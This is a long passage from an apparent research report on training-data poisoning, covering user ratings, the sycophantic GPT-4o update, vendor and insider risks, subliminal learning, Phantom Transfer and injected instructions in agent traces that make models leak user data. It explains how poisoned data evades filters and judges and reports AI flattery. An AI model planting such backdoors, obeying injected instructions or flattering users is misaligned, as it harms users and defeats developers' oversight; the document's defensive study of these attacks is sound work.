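People often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups learns to be wordy instead of asking questions. People also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learns to flatter. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can learn to score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.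 A rating may also reflect the user's satisfaction with earlier messages.

In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chatting nevertheless agreed well with a reward model built on trained annotators' judgements. So a signal can track quality across ordinary answers but stop doing so once a model is trained to maximise it. Meta kept these two signals as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Users' clicks can therefore influence which answer becomes a training example, but all the candidates come from Meta's own models. Meta adopted this approach to deal with noise and bias, but it also limits what an attacker could achieve with ratings.

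A developer might notice that such a signal has gone wrong by comparing conversations from the public with a second set written by its own staff and contractors. Meta had both for the twelfth of its 15 model versions. A reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. The update failed in a test with real users, where one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep the preference rate below 65%.

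Meta also asked three annotators to judge each of a set of answer pairs. Training a reward model on these judgements hardly improved its accuracy when it was tested against one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the accuracy of one type of reward model rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Individual verdicts were too noisy to show this improvement. A private chat normally has only one rating, so the developer cannot tell an unusual opinion from a dishonest rating without asking someone else.

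### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a direct reward signal in an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including the new signal, the use of memory and fresher data. According to the company, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

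OpenAI believes the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. That fits what Meta found about thumbs-ups at the end of conversations. OpenAI's view is an early assessment, not an experimental result, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

The model did well in OpenAI's offline tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

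The ratings that changed GPT-4o came from an enormous number of sincere users with similar preferences, not from attackers. The case shows that ratings can change a widely used model within one update, and that a developer may not recognise the change before release. Because so many users were involved, it does not show that a small group could have had the same effect.

The trial with real users was a weak safeguard partly because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, comparisons between answers and how much people use the product. If ratings have made a model worse, it may well still pass a test based on ratings. A coordinated group could in principle distort both the training and the test. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight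 to expert testers, whose judgement does not depend on user feedback.

### What developers allow themselves to train on

King and colleagues studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely.

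Anthropic has since asked its users to allow or refuse training on their new and resumed chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The next table compares Anthropic's current rules, from *Is my data used for model training?*, with OpenAI's, from *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Google's, from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers to privacy questions, last updated in May 2026.

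| Developer | Individual users' chats | Chats that a user rates or comments on | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May be training data unless the user opts out; Temporary Chats are not | The entire conversation may be training data, even after an opt-out | Not training data unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | May be training data if the user allows it; incognito chats are not | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Not training data unless the customer sends feedback or otherwise agrees |
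| Google | Training data while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; temporary chats are not | Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats if the setting is off | Other terms may apply to work and school accounts |

The third column matters most for poisoning because, at all three companies, a thumbs-up sends the company the surrounding conversation as well as the rating. An adversary can therefore use the button to add a chosen conversation to the candidates for training. The companies still decide which candidates to use, and none of them discloses in these policies how many it selects.

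Opt-outs protect users who want privacy, but they do not restrain an adversary, who will leave training switched on. They may even help the adversary slightly, because if half of all users opt out and the adversary does not, the adversary's share of the remaining chats doubles. Excluding business use by default is more helpful, because it covers the programming interfaces through which software can send large numbers of prompts. An adversary who wanted to produce ratings in bulk would have to automate ordinary accounts, which a developer is more likely to notice.

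Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, even without the user's permission. An adversary can get a conversation flagged, and so possibly into the training data, by writing something that breaks the rules. Flagged conversations should therefore have a low trust grade too, even though they are used to make the system safer.

### Privacy and the search for coordinated accounts

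Chats can contain medical problems, family quarrels and business secrets, which is good reason to separate them from names and accounts. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Meta filters out identifying information before annotation and training, according to Nie and colleagues.

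Separating ratings from account records also makes an attack harder to find. Suppose 100 accounts each submit two ratings in favour of the same insecure code. With account records, the developer might see that all 100 accounts opened in the same week, use the same type of device and rate nothing else. Without them, it has 200 ratings that could have come from 200 programmers with the same bad habit. The developer also can't enforce a limit on ratings per account if it can't tell which ratings came from the same account.

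The loss is greatest when the developer discovers the attack late. If it catches one of the accounts a year later, it will want to remove everything that account contributed and look for similar accounts. That requires a link from the account to the training items. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that when people make requests about their own data, it has only a limited ability to find what its training data contains about them.

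Removing the link between a chat and the user's account can also work against privacy. When Google users delete their activity, chats that reviewers have already seen stay in storage for up to three years, because Google no longer connects them to the account. A user who wants a chat erased and a developer who wants to erase an attacker's chats both need a record of which account each chat came from.

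The developer can avoid part of the conflict by applying per-account limits and searching for coordinated behaviour first, then storing the results with each item and deleting the identity. Anthropic's statement that it removes the user ID before using feedback does not specify whether it runs any such checks first. Removing near-duplicates does not require an identity, since it compares only the content.

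Checks made at the start cannot use what the developer learns later. To be able to check items again, the developer could replace each user ID with a random code and give the key to a separate security team, which would destroy it after a fixed period. Trainers would see which items came from the same account without learning whose account it is. This protects users less well than deleting the IDs, because the key can leak and several chats under one code may reveal a person even without it. Because each code identifies only an account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts will appear as 1,000 authors unless the security team can also compare devices, payments or times of use.

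## Data from contractors, vendors and staff

A developer may know a chatbot user only as an account name, but it employs its staff and pays its contractors, so it can check who they are before they write any training data. A source is tightly controlled if it has these features:

- The developer or its supplier knows the authors' names.
- A contract makes the authors or the supplier liable for what they deliver.
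- Nobody else can write to the data.
- Someone reviews the data before training.
- The data arrives in fixed deliveries, so the developer can compute a hash on arrival and notice later changes.

Few sources have all five. Staff may keep editing their files for months, so their data has no fixed delivery. A vendor (a company that recruits annotators and manages their work) delivers finished files, but the developer may never learn who wrote them.

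### From the order to the training set

Suppose a developer hires a vendor to supply 5,000 example answers to programming questions. The vendor passes some of the work to a subcontractor, and 50 annotators write 100 answers each. The table shows who could alter the batch before it reaches the training set.

| Step | Who could alter the batch | What they could change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
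| Order | The developer's staff who write the instructions | Every answer, for example by requiring an insecure method | Colleagues who read the instructions |
| Recruitment | The vendor's project managers; the subcontractor | Who writes the answers | Identity and skills checks |
| Writing | Annotators, and anyone they pass the work to | Their own 100 answers | The vendor's review |
| Vendor's review | Reviewers and project managers | Any answer they may correct or reject | A second reviewer; a log of edits |
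| Delivery | The vendor's technicians; anyone with stolen passwords | Any file | Hashes computed before the attacker got in |
| Filtering | Engineers who maintain the developer's filters | Which answers remain | Approval of changes to the filters |
| Storage and mixing | Engineers with write access | Any answer, and how often the model trains on it | Access logs; approval by a second person |

The annotators are the largest group, but each can alter only 2% of the batch. Fewer people have access at later stages, but most of them can reach the whole batch. Attacks on the annotators' instructions are easy to overlook. If someone tampers with the instructions, honest annotators will write the poisoned answers, and tracing those answers will lead to 50 innocent people.

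### The case for a high grade

Far fewer people can write to this batch than to the web, and the batch is small enough to read. If one annotator has poisoned all 100 of their answers, a reviewer who reads 250 answers at random has the following chance of reading at least one poisoned answer:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^250 ≈ 99.4%

In the earlier example of a billion web documents, reading 100,000 of them gave a chance of only 2.5%.

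The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned answer. If they recognise one in ten, the chance of catching any in the sample falls to about 39%. Reading the whole batch would raise that chance to nearly 100%, but would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes an answer. Both percentages assume that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising each poisoned answer. If all 100 contain the same trigger and the reviewer sees nothing odd about it, they will approve every one.

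Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors somewhat easier to detect in post-training data, because the trigger appears there in plain text. That advantage disappears with disguised attacks such as Phantom Transfer.

Contracts are another argument for a high grade, because a vendor that delivers poisoned data could lose its customers. Mercor, a US company that hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to produce training data, earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. But the breach did not ruin Mercor, which by July was in talks with investors to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*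 (Dina, 2026). Customers might react more strongly to proven poisoning, but poisoning is much harder to prove than a breach.

### Who wrote the answers

Names and contracts are useful only if the named person did the work. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, the Croatian version of an investigation into Mercor, describes two cases in which the company's control over its writers appears to have failed. Mercor had about 50,000 experts, so even a source with restricted access can have many writers.

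In the first case, several former employees told Forbes that the manager of Mercor's account with Anthropic had enrolled his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A former employee told Gazetteer SF, a local news outlet, that the project required doctoral-level expertise in computer science and that the father did most of the work. The father may have been well qualified, and Forbes does not report any fault in the data.

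According to two of Forbes's sources, the scheme was discovered because contractors had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic, and Anthropic was unaware of it. Mercor's spokesperson said that the company recovered the money and that clients suffered no financial loss. The vendor's own manager could decide who wrote the data and hide that from the customer, so a control that protects the data's integrity had failed. There is no evidence that anyone used this opportunity to poison the data.

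The second case is more worrying for security. Five former employees told Forbes that Mercor had suspected since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for it under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for American AI companies such as Anthropic. One of the first suspects was a trusted project leader, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud detection systems confirmed the suspicion. In video interviews, an employee saw what looked like an office full of people wearing identical headsets behind one candidate, then the same room from another angle behind a different candidate. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and hired an outside company to verify identities.

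Colleagues regarded the suspected operatives as some of the best programmers on the platform, so a review that looks only for good code would have favoured them. People at Mercor reportedly worried that the operatives could see what kinds of data AI companies value most, which would be a failure of confidentiality. The operatives could also write training data, which put its integrity at risk, but Forbes reports no altered data, and such schemes usually aim to earn money for the North Korean state.

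Companies other than data vendors also face this kind of identity fraud. Gerut (2026) reports in Fortune that a network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. A judge sentenced the network's organiser to nine years in prison in April 2026. When an author uses someone else's name, the developer cannot judge that author's motives or hold them to account.

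When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the record is similarly wrong about who wrote it. The answer is listed as a person's work, but it should be graded no higher than the model that wrote it. The annotator may only want to finish sooner, and a reviewer who checks for fluent, correct answers may well prefer the chatbot's.

A vendor could watch annotators' screens to detect when relatives or chatbots do the work, but the recordings would contain private material that thieves could take. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that the March breach exposed screenshots. Mercor disputes the claims.

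### A leak is not a poisoning

The Mercor breach began when attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models. Security researchers cited in Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* said the code was meant to collect login credentials on a large scale. Mercor said it was one of thousands of victims.

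The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Its samples included internal messages and videos of contractors interacting with AI systems. Mercor has not confirmed the amount or that the material is genuine. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the alleged price of a non-exclusive copy was $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays its contractors every day. He adds that it is unclear how much annotated data the leak contained.

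The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, partly because the breach may have exposed how leading developers train their models. The attackers compromised LiteLLM's integrity by changing its code, but the reported failure at Mercor was one of confidentiality, since copying a training file does not alter it.

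A data theft can make later poisoning easier. A stolen password may let its holder change files as well as read them, and an attacker can learn from leaked instructions what kind of answer a developer will accept. After such a breach, a developer should check the vendor's files against hashes computed before the attackers got in. Without such hashes, the developer cannot show that the files are unchanged.

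### Bought training environments

Some vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated software workplaces with their own tasks and grader. Mercor entered this market in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, which designs these environments. 茄子 reports that some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks.

An attacker could poison a training environment through its scoring rule instead of through text. For example, the grader might give full marks to programs that skip a security check. The model would write these insecure programs during training and be rewarded for each one. Over 10,000 attempts, one line of the grader's code could influence the model thousands of times, so the number of poisoned items would be a poor measure of the model's exposure.

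The developer would have to inspect the grader's code and check how it scores known bad answers, because the environment's task descriptions would not reveal the problem. This risk follows from how reinforcement learning works, not from a documented attack. Even a developer that found such a rule might not be able to tell sabotage from a programming mistake.

### Small batches, large effects

A small amount of this data can change a model's behaviour, which is an argument against giving it a high grade. In fine-tuning experiments, Wan and colleagues and Souly and colleagues planted behaviours with about 100 poisoned examples or fewer. One annotator in the example batch supplies that many, and could write them in a working week at twenty a day. An adversary who posts comments on the web would have to try thousands of pages to do the same.

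The researchers put their poisoned examples directly into the training data, whereas an annotator's answers must first pass review, and later training may weaken their effect. Annotators often don't know which company's model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This makes it harder for a malicious annotator to target a particular developer, but they may guess the customer from the instructions, or may not care which model learns the backdoor.

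The vendor could limit each annotator to 20 answers. An attacker would then need five annotators to supply 100 poisoned answers, but the vendor would need 250 annotators instead of 50 and would have to check all their identities. The limit gives less protection than it seems to if one group controls several accounts, which the scenes in Mercor's video interviews suggest is possible.

Banerjee and Aarne judge that developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text, but they cite no evidence. The Mercor cases give this some support, since people whom the vendor had not properly identified apparently worked on data for leading developers. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, frontier developers probably do not yet track all their training data in a tamper-proof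 way, but this too is a judgement from outside the companies.

Other evidence suggests that developers do check some data carefully. Meta had annotators read a selection of users' conversations before it trained on them, while the public process for the web corpus Dolma 3 relies on automatic filters. Developers also pay high prices for expert data, so they have a commercial reason to inspect it. There is fairly good evidence that at least one large vendor has weak checks on authors, but little public evidence about how carefully developers check the answers. That is a reason to keep vendor data in the middle grade, below data from staff, until a vendor can show who wrote each item.

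### The insider

An employee can do things that an annotator cannot. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior researchers and engineers as well as executives, because those researchers and engineers handle training data and model weights directly and their actions attract less attention.

An insider's biggest advantage is access to the filters. An insider with a copy of a filter can test candidates in private and submit only the ones that pass, so a high catch rate against outsiders offers no protection against insiders. The developer also doesn't see a suspicious number of rejected items.

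Forethought suggests that an attacker who can repeatedly test attacks against the defences may have a very strong advantage. It proposes measuring this with experiments in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect the attack. The attackers would first face fixed defences that they cannot practise on. If they failed, they would gain further abilities one at a time, such as adding more data, testing against the filters or examining the model during training. Comparing the results would show which kind of access a developer most needs to restrict.

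Access to a partly trained model could also help an insider find harmless-looking examples that push it towards a hidden behaviour. Forethought therefore recommends extra caution with data that someone creates during a training run. But replacing the finished model with a tampered version could be much easier than poisoning the training data, so tight control of the training files has limited value if the model itself is less well protected.

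### Approval, secrecy and planted tests

Under two-person approval, nobody can change a dataset or a filter alone. If 200 people can change the training files and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for an adversary, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18%, while the chance that at least two do is under 2%. The benefit is smaller if a manager can put pressure on the second person, if one thief steals both passwords, or if approvers click "yes" without reading. Approvers are strongly tempted to do this because careful approval takes a second expert's time for every change.

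Dividing knowledge of the filters among teams makes it harder for an insider to test an attack against every filter. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of one team that detects spam and another that looks for hidden messages. However, engineers who cannot see the whole process work more slowly and may build worse filters. The few people who know the whole process also become more powerful and more attractive for an adversary to recruit.

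Planted test items are known bad examples that the filters should catch. If one gets through, someone may have replaced or weakened a filter. The strength of the test depends on the number and variety of items. If a filter catches all 20 planted items, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of similar ones. To support a figure of 99.9%, the filter would have to catch all of about 3,000 items. Even then, the result would not apply to kinds of poisoned data that the planted items did not include.

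The same method can measure how often human reviewers recognise a bad answer. In both cases, the people being tested must not know which items are planted, or an insider could make sure the filter catches only those. Someone must also remove every planted item before training, because otherwise the developer would be training on poisoned data that it added itself.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow down work, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. The measures make poisoned data less likely to reach the training set, but no less harmful if it does. A model that trains on 100 poisoned answers learns the same behaviour whether they came from a vetted employee or a stranger. Named authors and fixed deliveries help a developer find the poisoned batch and retrain without it, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour, and by then the model may have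 been in use for months.

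## Training data written by models

Contractors sometimes submit a chatbot's answers as their own, but developers also use models to write training data on purpose. No person wrote this text, so a developer has to decide whose baseline trust level it inherits.

### Three possible grades for one batch

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 example answers about setting up home routers. One of its engineers downloads an openly released model, gives it threads from a public forum, and has it write a question and an answer from each thread. The batch's trust level could be based on the engineer, the model or the forum.

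| Grade taken from | Grade | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who runs the model | High | Instructions that ask for an insecure setting |
| The downloaded model | Middle | A habit from its training, such as favouring one router maker |
| The forum threads | Lowest | Posts that tell readers to switch off the firewall |

The engineer's grade isn't enough to judge the files by, even though they come from inside the company, because the engineer may never read the answers. If someone posts the firewall advice in 200 threads, the model may well repeat it in about 200 answers, however honest the engineer is. The forum's grade isn't enough either, because a compromised model could write bad answers from threads that contain nothing wrong.

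The batch should therefore get no more than the lowest of the three:

grade of output ≤ min(operator, generating model, material it read)

This applies Biba's lowest-level rule to one writing job rather than to everything the model trained on. A post that the model reads while writing can end up almost whole in its answer. One post among trillions of training tokens rarely has that effect, so a web-trained model need not get the same grade as the worst page it trained on. The middle grade for the downloaded model is a judgement that assumes a known publisher.

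If the engineer replaced the forum threads with the manufacturers' manuals, the batch's grade could rise only as high as the model's. The limit is needed because a model's flaws don't always show in the text it writes, so even a careful reader can't always remove them.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never received the instruction. When they asked the student for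 its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could change every parameter, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small add-on to the model, the rate was 87%. The add-on comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

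W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how many directions the change can take, and α sets the size of the change. The 87% figure came from rank 1, the smallest possible.

Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so the experiments need a comparison. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from a model without the trait and counted only the difference from these controls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also rules out the fine-tuning procedure as the source of the bias in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

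As a further control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies. This kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their link to the prompts. Transfer fell sharply, so the signal lay mostly in the sequences rather than in which numbers appeared. This result may not hold for every model. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, but in OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%.

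Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filtering had missed some references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not match them to their traits better than chance. Her suspicion is less persuasive for lists of three-digit numbers than it would be for prose, where an allusion is easy to miss.

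### How much the shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher, with Δ small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to the parameters. A training step of size η that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

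Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also tends to move in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls. A student built on a different base model has a different J, and its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The derivation assumes that the trait is in the teacher's parameters, but a hidden instruction leaves them unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a link between the two cases. They argue that a single vector added to the model's internal activations carries the trait, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

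Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was usually tiny. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain among those of 0.8 points. The largest of these gains was 61.1 points, so strong transfer between different base models is unlikely but possible.

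The shared base mattered less in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. With this method, a reviewer would have no teacher-written text to inspect.

Researchers still disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues called it an artefact of LoRA because it vanished at high ranks and under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. With 500,000 lists, they also got strong transfer under full fine-tuning. But in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got meaningful transfer from a hidden instruction in only one of four models, and none for ideas more complex than a single preference.

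Nief and colleagues' other finding matters more for testing. They fine-tuned a Qwen student under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned the wolf, the teacher's favourite, compared with 13.0% under no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The system prompt had become an unintended trigger, so a developer who tested the student under another prompt could have missed the preference.

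### Why the generator's identity matters

A list of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats looks like a list from any other model, and a reader cannot tell from the text which model wrote it or under what instructions. The danger also depends on which model trains on the list, since the same file can change one student model but not another. For security, the data's provenance record should therefore identify the model that generated it. Feng and colleagues add that an audit of synthetic data should consider how the developer will train on it.

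When a developer uses one version of a model to write post-training data for another, the teacher and student match as closely as possible. An outsider can get the same match with any openly released model by downloading it, giving it a trait, and publishing its output for others who fine-tune that model. Nobody has documented such an attack, and most of the evidence for this kind of trait transfer concerns simple preferences. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can transfer this way.

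Testing the generator for unwanted traits is worthwhile but not sufficient. In Tang and colleagues' distillation experiments, teachers with similar measured preferences passed them on to very different degrees. Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems with their own goals among the possible adversaries, and subliminal learning suggests that such a system might influence its successor without trying to.

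### Filters that knew what to look for

Few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted the method to ordinary prose. Their teacher gave short answers to the 52,000 requests in a public dataset, under hidden instructions to favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target. They also had a language model rate each answer three times and dropped any it flagged as hinting at the preference.

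The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, yet student models from several families acquired the preference. The researchers tried 11 defences on the data. A check for unusual word frequencies and a language model judge each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, even when tuned to the attack. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset, so they did little better than chance. Both methods caught every poisoned item in a conventional backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word.

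The table shows how often two students named the target as their favourite after three treatments of the data. Removing a random tenth of the data is the comparison.

| Student and target | Random 10% removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
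| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the Reagan figure for GPT-4.1 Mini by more than two thirds. It also raised the United Kingdom figure, so paraphrasing can help but is unreliable.

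The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. In a test with smaller amounts, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found that the number is what matters for ordinary backdoors. Because clean data dilutes this kind of poison, a stranger who controls a few hundred items in a large dataset would probably achieve little. A compromised generator is a more realistic threat because it writes the whole batch.

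The researchers also planted a backdoor, a preference for Catholicism that grew much stronger when the prompt mentioned Reagan. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing reliably stopped the backdoor. Direct questioning of the finished models raised suspicion in every test of the plain pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% for a clean model, but it worked much less well on the backdoor.

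Later work suggests that the poison is not always invisible. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which people and language models could often identify subtle traces of the preference by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post about the same kind of attack, says that it "isn't strictly subliminal" because the text keeps associations with the target. One answer that the judge removed from the pro-British dataset listed "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model turned into "trash bags". Such associations would also explain why the preference passes between unrelated models, which seldom happens when the data consists of numbers.

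These replies weaken the claim that nobody can detect the attack, but they don't make filtering much easier. "Bin liners" is a good answer, and a filter that deleted every British term like it would remove a lot of harmless text. A developer who notices a British slant across thousands of answers would do better to distrust the source and reject the whole batch than to filter individual answers.

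Feng and colleagues tested another plausible defence, penalties that keep the student close to the original model during fine-tuning, and found that they strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences, both in Phantom Transfer and with number data.

### Hostile pages in an agent's training data

The teacher in Phantom Transfer was biased from the start, but a sound teacher can also produce poisoned data if it reads hostile material while it works. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, record each step, and fine-tune a smaller model on the recordings, called traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the pages or tools the teacher encounters. The attacker hides an instruction there that tells the teacher to send user data to an outside server. If the teacher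 obeys, its trace becomes a training example of obeying, so the attacker poisons the dataset without editing it directly.

| | Customer service with tools (τ-Bench) | Web browsing (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Training examples | About 4,000 | About 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Completes its task, before and after fine-tuning | 22.6%, then 43.8% | 0.6%, then 16.3% |
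| Obeys the hostile instruction, before and after | 17%, then 100% | 41%, then 91.7% |

The students became better at their tasks and far more obedient to the attacker. The poison did not cause the improvement. The students were compared with one that had no fine-tuning, and the ordinary examples are enough to explain the difference in task success. But a developer who sees task success nearly double has little reason to look for a fault.

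The web traces had also passed two automatic checks before training. One model described each trace's apparent goal, and another scored how well the steps fitted that goal. A trace can pass both checks even if some of its steps leak data.

Dedicated safety filters only partly helped. The best one caught 69.3% of the poisoned web traces without flagging any harmless ones. About 380 poisoned traces would remain, more than the 225 that were enough to produce some effect when Boisvert and colleagues planted them directly. On the customer service data, the filter that caught the most found 20.8% of the poisoned traces and wrongly flagged about half of the harmless ones.

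Reinforcement learning didn't remove a backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer service model that they had poisoned directly and rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on task completion, so nothing discouraged the leak.

In the environment experiment, the researchers tested each student with the same hostile instruction its teacher had encountered. They therefore showed that the student had become more obedient to that instruction, but not that a harmless-looking phrase alone would trigger the behaviour.

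The grade of an agent's trace should account for every page and tool response the agent read. A trace from the developer's own test sites can keep the teacher's grade, but one that includes an open forum should drop to the forum's grade. Grading traces individually lets the developer keep the better traces.

### When rewriting counts as endorsement

Rewriting a web page is also a kind of generation, and the new text can keep the original's faults. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase paragraphs of up to 225 words in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the number of poisoned documents that would have to reach the rewriting step for 250 to still be poisoned afterward.

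| What the attacker planted | Share that kept it | Documents needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|
| A word-for-word repetition of the prompt | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| Random characters | 1.2% | About 21,000 |
| A trigger attached to harmful answers | 6.7% | About 3,700 |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% | About 360 |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | About 380 |

After rewriting, planting the artificial strings took 15 to 100 times as much effort, but planting a claim took only about 50% more. Rewriting also separated most of the harmful answers from their trigger. A model trained on such answers might give them to anyone, but ordinary safety tests would be more likely to detect this behavior than a backdoor.

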